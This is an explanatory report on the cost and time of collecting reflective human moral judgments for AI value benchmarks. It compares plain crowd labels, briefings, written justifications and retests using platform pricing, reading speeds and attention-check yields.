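# The cost and speed of collecting reflective human judgments for large value benchmarks

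## The four survey designs and what a plain crowd label costs

A value benchmark is a set of questions that tests whether a language model, an AI system that produces text, judges moral and social matters the way people do. There is no answer key for questions such as whether a hospital may pass over the patient who has waited longest, so the makers of the benchmark have to ask people and compare the model's answers with theirs. They have to ask several people because people often disagree. In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 62 moral stories from psychology papers to 25 people each, and for 29 of the stories, between 40% and 60% answered "yes". *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models with the full distribution of human verdicts on a dilemma, whereas earlier work had typically kept only the majority's. Its 22,451 dilemmas come from a Reddit forum whose users had already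 posted their verdicts for free, but researchers who want to choose their own questions and respondents have to pay for the answers.

Crowd labels usually come from online workers who read a scenario once and click within seconds, and some researchers doubt that such clicks show what people value. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked the same people the same questions about who should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On the controversial questions, people departed from their own more common choice around 10–18% of the time. Speed seems to matter too. In *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, Zhang and Huang (2026) found that people chose to help someone in danger more often with a three-second limit than with no limit. Neither result proves that slower answers are truer, and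 Boerstler and colleagues even found less stability on the questions people took longer to answer, presumably because those were harder. But the results do give benchmark makers a reason to want answers that people have thought about, and so to ask what those answers cost.

### One item in four forms

Each scenario or question in a benchmark is an item, and one respondent's answer to one item is a label. An item about a donated kidney might run like this:

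> A hospital has one donated kidney and two patients who match it equally well. Maria is 34, has two young children and has waited one year. Doctors expect the transplant to give her about twenty more years of life. Peter is 58, has no dependants and has waited seven years, longer than anyone else on the list. Doctors expect the transplant to give him about ten more years. Whoever does not get this kidney will stay on dialysis and could die before another becomes available. After a short meeting, the hospital's transplant committee gives the kidney to Maria, not Peter.
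>
> Is the committee's decision morally acceptable? Yes / No

A plain label is a single answer given at first sight, with no briefing, no delay and no request for reasons. *MM-SCALE* (2026), a benchmark of moral judgment about pictured situations, uses roughly this kind of label. Workers saw an image with three to five short scenarios, rated each scenario on a five-point scale of moral acceptability, and marked whether the picture, the text or both had influenced them most.

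Three other designs try to prompt more thought, and a label from any of them is a reflective label. In an informed survey, respondents read a factual briefing before they answer. For the kidney item, the briefing might explain how long patients of different ages survive on dialysis, how many years a transplant adds, how existing waiting lists rank people, and which objections doctors and patients raise against that ranking. Respondents then read the same hundred words and answer the same yes-or-no question.

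The justification-prompted design drops the briefing and adds a text box under the question: "Explain your answer in two or three sentences." *Reading Books is Great, But Not if You Are Driving!* (2023), a dataset of everyday norms, used this design. Five workers per situation judged whether an action was appropriate and explained why in their own words. Other workers then reviewed the explanations so the researchers could drop implausible ones. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) used a spoken version, in which interviewers showed people pairs of kidney patients and encouraged them to explain their reasoning as they chose between them.

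The last design, the delayed retest, gives the same respondent the same item again after days or weeks. The researcher does not remind Maria's supporters how they answered before, and may also disguise the repeat, as Boerstler and colleagues did when they swapped the two patients between left and right and shuffled the order of their features. A retest does not require anyone to think harder, but it lets the researcher separate the judgments that stayed the same from those that changed. This comparison is possible only for respondents who come back. The share of first-session respondents who complete a later session is the retention rate.

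### The terms of the cost formula

Survey platforms sell respondents' time, so the price of a label depends on the hourly rate. If respondents earn *w* per hour and the platform charges a fraction *f* of that pay as its fee, an hour costs *w*(1 + *f*) and a second costs *w*(1 + *f*)/3,600.

A respondent spends *t* seconds on each item. In each session, or single sitting, the respondent also spends *s* seconds reading a consent form and instructions and answering demographic questions, such as age and sex. This overhead occurs once per session, so spread over *n* items it adds *s*/*n* seconds to each.

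Some of the answers turn out to be worthless. The usable yield *y* is the share of paid-for answers that survive quality checks, and dividing by it turns the price of an answer into the price of an answer worth keeping. Finally, a design may require someone to prepare material for each item, such as a briefing. That expense, *P*, arises once per item, and the *K* respondents who answer the item share it. The whole formula for the cost *c* of one usable label is:

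> *c* = [*w*(1 + *f*) ÷ 3,600] × (*t* + *s*/*n*) ÷ *y* + *P*/*K*

*P* covers only what a design adds to an existing item, so it excludes the cost of writing the items. Nie and colleagues spent about $1,025 on student wages to transcribe their 206 stories (62 moral ones and 144 about causation), which is $5 a story, or $0.20 for each of the 25 labels a story received. Every design needs the items, so this cost does not affect the choice of design. *P* is zero for a plain label. A briefing raises both *P* and *t*. A request for reasons raises *t* and may lower *y*, and a retest makes the researcher pay for *t* twice.

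The reference case for comparing the designs is a benchmark of 5,000 items with 25 labels each, or 125,000 labels in total. Each item is a 100-word scenario with one closed question like the kidney item. Annotators earn $12 an hour, and the platform charges a fee of one-third on top. Each extra cent per label adds $1,250 to the total cost.

### Seconds per item

Pew Research Center's *How we keep our online surveys from running too long* gives a rule for estimating *t* before anyone has answered. Pew, an American polling organisation, caps its online panel surveys at 15 minutes because longer ones lose respondents. It used response times from past surveys to assign a point value to each type of question, and a survey may contain up to 85 points. An ordinary stand-alone question counts as 1 point, one statement in a battery of similar ones as 0.67, a rating from 0 to 100 as 1.5, and a question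 that lets people tick several answers as 2. Open questions, where people type their answers, count as 5 or 8 depending on how much detail they ask for. A short scenario, which Pew calls a vignette, counts as 1 point for every 50 words.

Eighty-five points in 900 seconds is 10.6 seconds per point. The reference case's 100-word scenario takes 2 points and its closed question takes 1, so *t* is 3 points, or about 32 seconds. This implies reading the scenario at about 283 words a minute, which is fast for a text that the reader then has to judge morally.

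The same points give a rough estimate of the overhead. If the consent form and instructions total 250 words and six demographic questions follow, the overhead is 11 points, or a little under two minutes. This adds about 6 seconds per item in a 20-item session but 23 seconds in a five-item session, where each label takes nearly three-quarters longer than the item alone. Longer sessions are therefore cheaper per label, until respondents tire and begin to answer badly.

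### Pay and platform fees

Prolific is an online platform where academics and companies recruit paid participants. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour and should pay at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of one third of that pay for universities and non-profit organisations, and 42.857% for companies. At the recommended pay, an academic team spends $16 an hour, the reference case's rate. A plain label that takes 32 seconds therefore has a base price of $0.14, before overhead or discarded answers.

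Connect, a competing platform, works similarly. CloudResearch's *How many participants are you recruiting?* lists a site minimum of $7.50 an hour, a baseline of $10 for fast data collection, and a fee of 25% for academic and non-profit researchers and 40% for everyone else.

| Platform | Hourly pay | Academic: per hour | Academic: per plain label | Other customers: per hour | Other customers: per plain label |
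|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, minimum | $8.00 | $10.67 | $0.094 | $11.43 | $0.101 |
| Prolific, recommended | $12.00 | $16.00 | $0.141 | $17.14 | $0.151 |
| CloudResearch, minimum | $7.50 | $9.38 | $0.083 | $10.50 | $0.093 |
| CloudResearch, baseline | $10.00 | $12.50 | $0.110 | $14.00 | $0.124 |

Most of the spread in the table comes from pay rather than the platform. An academic team that pays $12 an hour on Connect spends $15 an hour in total, or $0.13 a label, which is less than a cent below Prolific. Paying only the minimum would cut the cost of the reference label by a third, but both companies advise against it for demanding work. Prolific warns that $8 may not be enough to keep people engaged, and suggests paying more for effortful studies, for unusual populations and for "AI taskers", its pool of workers with experience in rating AI systems. Such workers cost noticeably more.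 For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers hired fact checkers from that pool at £15 an hour. Reflective labels take effort, so $12 is nearer a floor for them than a middle estimate. Prolific also warns that a very high reward can bias the sample towards people who feel they cannot turn it down.

Prolific charges nothing beyond its standard fee for representative samples or existing screening questions, so an academic team can recruit a cross-section of a country at the same $16 an hour. Value-added tax, where it applies, is charged on the fee but not on workers' pay. A shortage of workers should not push the price up either, since the reference case needs 6,250 sessions of 20 items each. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives Prolific's active pool as 101,954 people in the United States and 53,504 in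 the United Kingdom.

Many older budgets refer to Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), for years the default source of crowd labels, but the marketplace closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs* (2026). Its fee for this kind of work was also higher than the basic 20% rate suggests. Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing* lists another 20% on any task with ten or more respondents, so the fee for a benchmark with 25 labels per item would normally have been 40%, more than Prolific charges academics today.

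### The estimate against measured times and real budgets

Thirty-two seconds is an estimate from one pollster's rule and needs checking against respondents' actual times. The moral choice itself takes only a small part of it. In the kidney studies of Boerstler and colleagues, which presented patients as short lists of features, the median response took 5 to 7 seconds. *Emotion and Deliberative Reasoning in Moral Judgment* reports decision times between 3 and a little over 7 seconds for a set of classic dilemmas, including the one about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. Zhang and Huang set their time limits at 3.0 and 1.9 seconds, one and two standard deviations below the mean of a pilot, so that mean must have been about 4.1 seconds. They had told the pilot participants to proceed immediately, so the figure is closer to a lower bound. Pew's single point for the question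 allows 10.6 seconds, which is longer than all of these times. The other two points, and so two-thirds of the price, are for reading the scenario. Cutting the scenario from 100 words to 50 would save almost five cents a label, far more than any change of platform at equal pay.

Workers on Prolific may also be quicker than Pew's panel. Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, gave the same survey, 106 questions and a video of about 75 seconds, to people from five sources. The median Prolific respondent finished in 625 seconds, or roughly 550 without the video. Pew's points predict close to 890 seconds if the personality and conspiracy-theory statements count as battery items and everything else as stand-alone questions. At the Prolific pace, a reference label would take about 20 seconds and cost $0.09. The comparison is loose because most of the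 questions were one-line statements about oneself, which are easier to skim than the case of Maria and Peter.

Published budgets for value datasets suggest the opposite. *MoCa* is the closest match to the reference case. Its stories averaged 135 words, and each received 25 answers to one yes-or-no question from Prolific workers paid $12 an hour. Nie and colleagues paid $2,500 for 205 hours of work and got 5,150 answers. Each label therefore took 143 seconds and cost $0.49 in wages, or about $0.65 with a one-third fee added.

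Longer stories explain a little of why the price is so much higher than $0.14, because 135 words and a question make 3.7 points, or 39 seconds. Short sessions explain some more. Each participant saw only five or six stories, so two minutes of overhead would add another 21 seconds to each. That still leaves more than half of the 143 seconds unexplained. One likely reason is that researchers on Prolific set a fixed reward based on their own guess at a session's length, and respondents who finish early still receive the full amount. At $12 an hour, $2,500 buys 208 hours, so the 205 hours may well be the time researchers paid for rather than measured time. Some of the stories also depend on fine distinctions about who caused what, and people may have read them twice.

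The advertised time has the same effect in a second budget. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each judge five exchanges between a user and a chatbot on five scales, such as toxicity and helpfulness. They spent about $6,000 on participants, which is $1.10 for each exchange a person judged and $0.22 for each of the 27,375 ratings. Each rating cost little because participants gave five ratings for every exchange they read. The study was advertised as taking 15 minutes, but the median participant took about ten. If the $6,000 also covered the platform's fee and the quarter of recruits whose answers the team discarded, the spending comes to around $16.40 an hour for the advertised time, almost exactly the reference rate, and about 50% more than that for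 the time people took.

So $0.14 is a low price, which a team can reach only with long sessions and a tight estimate of how long they last. Such an estimate is easy to get from a pilot. *MM-SCALE* timed one and set the reward so that the median worker would earn $12 an hour. The slower half earns less, which is a real objection if the $12 is meant to ensure fair pay. Douglas and colleagues paid for eight minutes on a survey that took the median Prolific worker more than ten.

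### Usable yield

Researchers find careless respondents mostly with attention checks, which are questions that anyone who reads them will get right. Ali and colleagues, for instance, included an instruction to select "Neutral" if the participant was reading carefully. Researchers also check for behaviour such as finishing faster than anyone can read or giving the same rating to everything.

How many responses are usable depends heavily on how strict the checks are. In the Douglas study, between 98% and 100% of Prolific respondents passed each of five attention checks. The researchers then applied a much stricter standard, under which a high-quality respondent could fail at most one of the five checks, needed a location and IP address that no one else shared, had to take at least three minutes, could not write nonsense in the comment box, and had to state at the end that their own data were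 good. 68% of the Prolific sample and 26% of the MTurk sample met that standard. Yet 98% of the same MTurk workers had passed the arithmetic check, so passing a single easy question is weak evidence that someone has read the rest of the survey.

The study also shows why the yield belongs in the formula. Douglas and colleagues paid less per respondent on MTurk ($1.15) than on Prolific ($1.29), but more than twice as much per high-quality respondent ($4.36 against $1.90). A high-quality respondent cost $2.00 on CloudResearch, which at the time filtered MTurk's workers, and $8.17 on the panel of the survey company Qualtrics. MTurk kept getting worse until it closed. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), the researchers' detectors flagged 83.7% of its respondents for using language models, against 8% on Prolific.

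Newer figures for Prolific look better than 68%, chiefly because the checks are milder. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* excluded 4 of its 424 participants for failing attention checks, a yield of 99%, but it recruited from a pre-qualified pool. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) ran two surveys with Prolific's own bot-detection tool, which rated 97.2% of American and 97.8% of British respondents as highly authentic and could not rate most of the rest. *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* compares several sources under a lenient rule that participants pass two of three checks. The Prolific sample lost almost no one, while the Qualtrics sample and one of two samples from the mobile survey company Pollfish lost between a fifth and a quarter. Ali and colleagues used two attention checks, a five-minute minimum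 and a search for uniform answers, and removed about 25% of their recruits, even though these were Prolific workers with approval ratings above 95%.

A value benchmark probably needs checks nearer the strict end, because a careless click on a yes-or-no item looks the same as a sincere one and 25 labels leave little room for noise. None of these checks proves that an attentive-looking answer came from a person, and researchers routinely approve the few AI-assisted submissions that Prolific gets.

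Researchers don't pay for every answer they discard. Prolific lets them reject submissions that show negligence, such as failed attention checks, and does not charge for participants who give up or run out of time. The usable share of paid answers is therefore somewhat higher than the usable share of all answers collected. Researchers still pay in full for answers they approve and later distrust, for example because a suspicious pattern shows up only in the analysis.

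Checking attention early also helps. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples*, a comparison with 13,053 respondents, finds that two attention checks near the start of a study improve the answers without making the sample less representative. In *Comparing age differences in cognition, personality, and political orientation*, Cohen, Lempert and colleagues (2026) placed three simple checks before the first question and kept no data from anyone who failed. They later excluded only 71 of the 1,829 people who passed and finished.

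High yield can come with less representative respondents, which the formula does not account for. Cohen and colleagues cite a comparison by Stagnaro and co-authors in which Prolific and CloudResearch provided careful answers from less representative people, while the panel company Lucid provided less careful answers from more representative people. Representativeness hardly matters for a study of reaction times, but developers of a benchmark meant to represent human values may want to buy some of their labels from a source like Lucid and accept the lower yield.

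A plain label in the reference case costs just under $0.17 on Prolific, with 20-item sessions and the two minutes of overhead, if every answer is usable. The cost rises to $0.18 if 95% of the paid-for answers are usable, and to $0.22 if only 75% are, which is the share Ali and colleagues kept.

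## Informed surveys: the cost of reading and writing briefings

A factual briefing raises the cost of each label because respondents have more to read and someone has to write the briefing and check that it is accurate and fair. The extra reading time adds cents per label, but the writing can add dollars, because a benchmark with 25 labels per item spreads the writer's pay over only 25 readers.

### Reading time

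If every item in the reference case has its own 300-word briefing, the briefing adds 6 points to the 3 for the scenario and its question, under Pew Research Center's rule of one point per 50 words. The nine points take about 95 seconds and cost $0.42 at $16 an hour, three times the base price of a plain label.

That price depends on a reading speed of 283 words a minute, and the average adult is slower. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found an average of 238 words a minute for silent reading of English non-fiction, with most adults between 175 and 300. Textbooks often give 300 as the normal speed, but Brysbaert thinks this is too high and notes that one much-cited table behind it describes ten readers who seem to have been undergraduates at MIT. Even 238 may be too high for a survey of the general public, since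 most of the studies tested university students. In one study that also tested other adults, the students read 248 words a minute and the other adults 218.

People also read more slowly when they expect questions about a text. The reading researcher R. P. Carver, whose work Brysbaert reviews, estimated 200 words a minute for someone preparing for a multiple-choice test. But regular survey takers have a reason to hurry, because their reward is fixed. In *Timing estimates for complex programmed surveys*, Loewen, Bauer and colleagues (2022) calculated panel members' speed in a long tobacco survey by dividing the number of words by the completion time. The panel members read 235 words a minute, and five research assistants who tried part of the same survey read 219. Both figures include the time spent choosing answers.

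At Brysbaert's average reading speed, with Pew's 10.6 seconds for the question, a label with a briefing takes 111 seconds and costs $0.50. At Carver's 200 words a minute, it takes 131 seconds and costs $0.58. At the panel members' pace, it takes about 104 seconds and costs about $0.46. The $0.42 estimate is at the low end, but the highest estimate is only about 16 cents more.

Briefings also reduce the number of items that fit in a session. After the 11 points of overhead, a 15-minute session under Pew Research Center's rule has 74 points left, enough for 24 plain items but only eight with briefings. Spreading the overhead over eight items instead of 20 brings the price of a label to $0.49 at Pew's reading speed, before accounting for any discarded answers.

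### Skimming and quizzes

These prices assume that respondents read the whole briefing, and many probably don't. For *Information processing in stated preference surveys*, Welling, Sagebiel and Rommel (2023) asked 1,686 people in Berlin and Stuttgart which kinds of urban garden they would pay for. Everyone first saw a page describing two types of garden in about 110 words (in the English translation). A random half also saw a second paragraph, about as long, on how gardens benefit a neighbourhood. Excluding the slowest readers, people spent 24 seconds on the page without the second paragraph and only 12 seconds longer with it. That works out to around 270 words a minute for the first 110 words, close to Pew's allowance, and more than 500 for the next 110, faster than Carver's estimate for skimming.

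Later in the survey, respondents judged eight statements about gardens, four of which concerned the second paragraph. People who had seen that paragraph did no better than people who hadn't. Loewen and colleagues also seem to expect skimming, since they leave on-screen help notes out of their word counts, reasoning that many respondents never read them. Skimming makes an informed survey cheaper, but the researcher still pays extra for something close to a plain label.

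Welling and colleagues tested a short comprehension quiz as a remedy. A random third of respondents answered three yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether visitors can use allotment gardens. Another third answered three questions about themselves, such as whether they would use a new garden nearby. The quiz added 40 seconds to the time spent on the page, and the personal questions added 25 seconds.

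A three-question quiz on every briefing would take forty seconds and add $0.18 at the reference rate, raising the price of a label from $0.42 to $0.60. The added $0.18 is more than the base price of a plain label.

The quiz improved later recall only slightly. It made almost no difference among people who saw only the first text. Among those who saw both paragraphs, quiz takers correctly judged, on average, a little under half a statement more out of eight. Welling and colleagues describe such effects as small and mostly not statistically significant, and the quiz did not clearly change what people said they would pay for a garden. A benchmark team could still use a quiz to find and exclude people who had not read the briefing. But the quiz would take time, the exclusions would leave fewer usable responses, and people who guessed on yes-or-no questions would still get about half of them right.

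### Time and dropout in the Dutch choice questionnaires

Dutch researchers have gone furthest in making respondents work through a briefing. *An instrument for collecting informed opinions* (Neijens, de Ridder and Saris, 1992) describes a survey of 1,574 people during a national debate on nuclear power in 1983. Each person received a booklet called the Choice Questionnaire, which covered six ways of meeting the demand for electricity and listed six to nine consequences of each, such as higher prices or acid rain. Respondents rated every consequence as an advantage, a disadvantage or unimportant, added up their ratings for each option, and chose three of the six. An interviewer explained the method, left the booklet at the respondent's home and collected it a week later.

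Nearly 7% of the booklets came back blank, and 80.7% of people completed every task. In Pew's much shorter surveys, about 1% of those who start give up. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because a paper booklet left at home for a week is easier to forget than a web page, but they suggest that a long informed survey can lose a fifth of its respondents. Those losses need not cost much on Prolific, which does not charge for participants who quit, but they can make the sample less representative. Older people and people with less education were somewhat less likely to finish the Dutch booklet, although age and education together explained only 5% of the variation.

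Rating the consequences took most of the effort, and it also seems to account for much of the benefit. Neijens and colleagues checked whether people chose the three options that their own ratings favoured. Only 37% of those who chose before seeing any information did so, compared with 48% of those who only read the information first, 57% of those who also rated the consequences, and 68% of those who also totalled their ratings. (The Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire*, an outline of the method by its developers, reports a larger difference, over 70% against 30%.) Some of the gain may reflect only a wish to be consistent, since people who have just totalled their ratings probably feel some pressure to follow the total. But the information did change people's choices. A separate group chose once without information and again after reading and rating it, and 48% of them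 changed at least one of their three options.

A benchmark briefing may therefore need ratings as well as text. If a 300-word briefing contained eight facts and respondents rated each one, the ratings would add 57 seconds, or $0.25, by Pew's allowance for statements in a battery. The label would then cost $0.68 in respondents' time.

Later versions moved the ratings onto a computer. Interviewers took a computer to the homes of 991 people in 1993 and 1994 for *Providing information in public opinion surveys* by van Knippenberg and Daamen (1996). Respondents had to pick two of six energy options, and only some pairs were possible. Among the least educated, 46% chose the pair that ranked first by their own ratings, compared with 55% of the most educated. Two months later, 202 of the respondents chose again without the information. The least educated changed an average of 1.1 of their two options,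 and the most educated changed 0.5. So people who finish an informed survey do not all use the briefing equally, and a yield based on attention checks would not measure this difference.

The best guide to completion time is a 2007 version, which people filled in on their own computers. In *How the Dutch evaluate CCS options in comparison with other CO2 mitigation*, De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues (2008) set a target average of one hour, so that even the slowest groups would finish within two. They allotted half the hour to instructions, practice and background on energy and global warming, including an 11-question quiz that showed the right answer after each reply. That left about 4.3 minutes for each of seven ways to cut emissions, so they limited the text on each to one page. A test on 109 people gave the researchers no reason to shorten the questionnaire.

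One thousand people finished the survey, and the researchers discarded the responses of 29 who went too fast to have read the text. Several of the 29 had given every consequence the same rating. The remaining 97% of completed responses were usable, but this figure excludes people who quit partway.

At the reference rate, an hour costs $16 per respondent. If only the seven overall grades count as labels, each costs $2.29, more than five times the $0.42 for a single item with a 300-word briefing. But respondents also rated at least 60 separate consequences. If those ratings can be used as labels too, the cost falls to about $0.24 per label.

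### Writing and checking the text

At an assumed preparation cost (*P*) of $50 per briefing and 25 labels per item (*K*), writing the briefing adds $2 to each label, nearly five times the $0.42 for the respondent's time. The time 25 people spend reading one briefing costs about $7 in total, so any briefing that costs more than that to write is more expensive to write than to read.

At $50 an hour, $50 pays for one hour of work. For the kidney item, that hour would have to cover finding the medical facts and waiting-list rules, summarising them and the main objections fairly, and having someone else check the result. One hour seems optimistic, and the Dutch questionnaires certainly took far more work.

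For the 2007 questionnaire, about 20 experts helped assemble the facts and a committee of six reviewed them. The researchers dropped consequences that all seven options shared, and most statements that something would not happen, because these lengthened the text without helping anyone choose. They also turned technical measures into everyday ones, so that a cost per kilowatt-hour became a percentage on the household bill. They then tested the text on 31 vocational students aged 14 to 16 and on the 109 members of the public, and took it back to the committee. According to de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, most of the committee's changes concerned balance, because some options sounded too good or too bad compared with the others.

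Researchers who had an earlier version to work from still needed experts. Mastop, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2014), in *Informed public opinions on CO2 mitigation options in the Netherlands*, thank 16 experts for evaluating the information in a newer questionnaire and another seven people for reviewing it. In the 1990s, van Knippenberg and Daamen also used only text that an independent committee had approved. Where experts disagreed, as they did on whether nuclear power would help nuclear weapons to spread, respondents read both views. The German researchers Welling and colleagues took similar care over a less contentious subject, how to describe six features of a garden. They held a workshop with city officials, ran four focus groups with 35 residents and tested the survey on 100 people.

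These accounts describe the work but don't give its cost, though a rough guess shows the scale. Suppose the two dozen outside experts and reviewers of the 2007 questionnaire each worked one eight-hour day at $50 an hour. Their time would cost $9,600, or about $1,370 for each of the seven options, not counting the researchers' own work. Because 971 people graded every option, this would be only $1.41 per grade. With 25 labels per item, the same expert time per item would cost about $55 a label. Informed surveys can afford expert committees because they ask many people about a few options, while a benchmark has many items with only a few labels each.

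A benchmark team could manage with a writer, one checker and a few test readers, but even this would add to the cost of each label. Ten test readers who each read a briefing and its item and took a three-question quiz would cost $6, or $0.24 for each of the 25 labels. Small editorial jobs can also take longer than expected. Loewen and colleagues report that timing one complicated survey, with staff reading different versions against a stopwatch, took 35 to 70 hours. They later automated the job by counting words, which would also work for briefings.

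Automating the writing itself could save much more. A language model can draft 300 words for about a cent, which leaves the checker's time as the main expense. If a checker on $50 an hour spent ten minutes on each draft, preparation would cost $8.33 a briefing, or $0.33 a label. Both the hourly rate and the ten minutes are assumptions. Ten minutes would not allow much checking, because reading the draft takes over a minute, leaving less than a minute per fact if there were ten to verify.

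A quick check would also be better at catching false statements than missing ones. A kidney briefing could give correct survival figures for younger and older patients, omit the unfairness of passing over someone who has waited seven years, and still look fine to a hurried checker. The Dutch committee spent most of its effort on this kind of problem. Model-written briefings also carry a risk specific to benchmarks. If the model favours one side of a question, its briefing may push respondents the same way, and similar models will then score well for agreeing with them. A team could test for this by giving some respondents a briefing that a person had written independently, but it would have to pay for that second briefing too.

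### One briefing for several items

Both costs fall when several items share a briefing. A respondent who reads 300 words once and then answers *b* items on the same topic spends only 1/*b* of the reading time on each, and the writing cost divides in the same way. In the reference case, before overhead and discarded answers, the price of a label becomes:

> $0.14 + ($0.28 + *P*/*K*) ÷ *b*

Here $0.14 pays for the scenario and question, and $0.28 for reading the briefing. The table applies this to the two assumed preparation costs.

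| Items per briefing (*b*) | Seconds per label | Respondents' time only | With a $50 briefing | With a model draft and ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | $0.42 | $2.42 | $0.76 |
| 2 | 64 | $0.28 | $1.28 | $0.45 |
| 5 | 44 | $0.20 | $0.60 | $0.26 |
| 10 | 38 | $0.17 | $0.37 | $0.20 |
| 20 | 35 | $0.16 | $0.26 | $0.17 |

With 20 items per briefing, even the $50 text adds only about 11 cents to the base price of a plain label. The session also fits within Pew's 15 minutes, since one briefing, 20 items and the overhead total 77 points.

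Sharing a briefing saves reading time only if the same person answers all the items soon after reading it. If 20 different people each answered one item, the team would still write the text only once but would pay for 20 readings. Respondents will also remember only so much by the twentieth question. Welling and colleagues estimate that, after allowing for lucky guesses, their respondents knew the answers to only about half of the statements about gardens, even within the same survey. Keeping the briefing on screen would help, but going back to it takes time. A shared briefing also lets one slanted sentence affect all 20 items.

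Policy questions on the same topic can often share a briefing. One page about dialysis, transplants and waiting lists could serve 20 questions on who should get a kidney, with patients of different ages, family circumstances and waiting times. The Dutch researchers similarly explained global warming once and then asked about seven ways to limit it.

A benchmark of unrelated dilemmas has few groups of items that can share a briefing. The page about dialysis doesn't help with a question about whether to reveal a friend's secret, and a collection like the Reddit dilemmas in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* consists largely of private disputes with few background facts in common. Many of these disputes may not need a briefing, because the scenario already contains everything relevant to the answer. A team with a mixed benchmark could write briefings only for topics where outside facts matter and several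 items can share a briefing, and use another reflective design for the rest.

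## Asking for written reasons: added time, skipped answers and AI-written text

Asking for written reasons takes no preparation for each item, so it suits the unrelated dilemmas that can't share a briefing. One text box with the same instruction works for all 5,000 items. But the team has to pay for respondents' extra time and for unusable answers, because some people leave the box empty, fill it with nonsense or have a chatbot write the text.

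### From a highlighted phrase to a full argument

The easiest task for respondents is to mark the words in the scenario that mattered most. On the kidney item, a respondent who disagrees with the committee might highlight "has waited seven years". Writing one sentence in their own words, such as "Peter waited longest, so it was his turn," takes more effort. Respondents could also write two or three sentences, or go further and answer the best objection, which here is probably that Maria stands to gain twice as many years of life.

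Pew's rule doesn't include a point value for highlighting. For the other requests, the totals in the table are the 3 points for the plain item plus Pew's 5 or 8 points for an open question. A reply to an objection counts as a second 8-point question.

| What the respondent does | Points | Seconds | Cost per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses yes or no | 3 | 32 | $0.14 |
| Also writes one sentence | 8 | 85 | $0.38 |
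| Also writes two or three sentences | 11 | 116 | $0.52 |
| Also answers an objection | 19 | 201 | $0.89 |

The rest of this section uses the 11-point version. It allows 8 points, or 85 seconds, for writing, which seems reasonable because a 40-word answer takes one minute at an assumed typing speed of 40 words a minute, leaving 25 seconds for thinking. Many people will write less than that. Pew Research Center's *Nonresponse rates on open-ended survey questions vary by demographic group, other factors* reports that answers to questions asking for at least a short sentence averaged 107 characters (roughly 19 words) among people with postgraduate degrees and 74 characters (roughly 13 words) among people with no more than a high school diploma. A team that asks for three sentences may often get one, and it will still pay for three if it set the reward by Pew's rule instead of a pilot.

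A 15-minute session has time for only six such items after the consent form and demographic questions. Spreading that overhead over six items raises the price per label to $0.60.

### The Mechanical Turk experiments

One set of experiments suggests that asking for reasons can add almost no time. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues paid workers on Mechanical Turk to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic, and reported the results in *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016). *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) later analysed the same data in more detail. The experiments tested three task designs on 700 pages. Five workers judged each page in each design, giving 3,500 judgments per design.

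In the standard design, workers only graded the page, on a four-point scale from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the rationale design, they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support their grade. In the two-stage design, one worker supplied a grade and an excerpt, and four reviewers then confirmed or changed the grade and explained why in their own words.

McDonnell and colleagues expected the copying to take a lot of time. In an earlier study by Zaidan and co-authors, three annotators had taken twice as long with film reviews when they highlighted telling phrases. The McDonnell pilot therefore paid 10 cents for the rationale task and 5 cents for the standard one. But workers who had completed at least 20 tasks were equally fast at both, so the main experiment paid 5 cents for either. In that experiment, workers with this much experience averaged 27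 seconds without an excerpt and 29 seconds with one. Two more seconds would cost less than a cent at the reference rate, whereas doubling the time would add $0.14.

Workers asked for excerpts also judged pages more accurately. The researchers compared the workers' grades with official ones from a long-running evaluation of search engines, counting each page as relevant or not. A single worker matched the official grade 65% of the time without excerpts and 80% with them. The majority vote of five workers matched it 84% of the time without excerpts and 92% with them. Three workers with excerpts came close to 90%, so 15 cents of pay bought more accuracy than 25 cents did without excerpts. The researchers ignored the content of the excerpts in this comparison, which suggests that the request itself made people more careful.

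However, the two-second difference is based on few people. About 415 workers took part in each design, and only 8% (about 33 people) completed 20 tasks, although they supplied around half of the judgments. Workers in both designs were slower at first, and their times fell more gradually in the rationale design. Kutlu and colleagues also note that equal pay may have led some workers to avoid the rationale task, abandon it or rush it.

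### Why moral reasons take longer

A worker who judges a web page has to find the relevant passage anyway, so copying it takes only a moment more. But the kidney item contains no passage that settles the question. Highlighting "has waited seven years" identifies a fact without explaining why it should outweigh ten extra years of life. The deciding reason may not be in the scenario, for instance if the respondent believes that hospitals should always follow the queue. Kutlu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem, because no excerpt can prove that a whole page is irrelevant. Some workers who had to supply an excerpt wrote "N/A".

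The reviewers in the two-stage design are better evidence on writing reasons, because they explained their grades in their own words. They needed only 26 seconds per task. Their task was easier because they could react to someone else's grade and excerpt, but the result suggests that practised people can write a short reason quickly. Typing a 12-word reason at 40 words a minute takes 18 seconds. If we add only this typing time and no time to think, a reference label would take 50 seconds and cost $0.22, which is a reasonable lower limit.

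Few respondents in a value benchmark would get that much practice. At six items per session, they would reach their twentieth item only in the fourth session.

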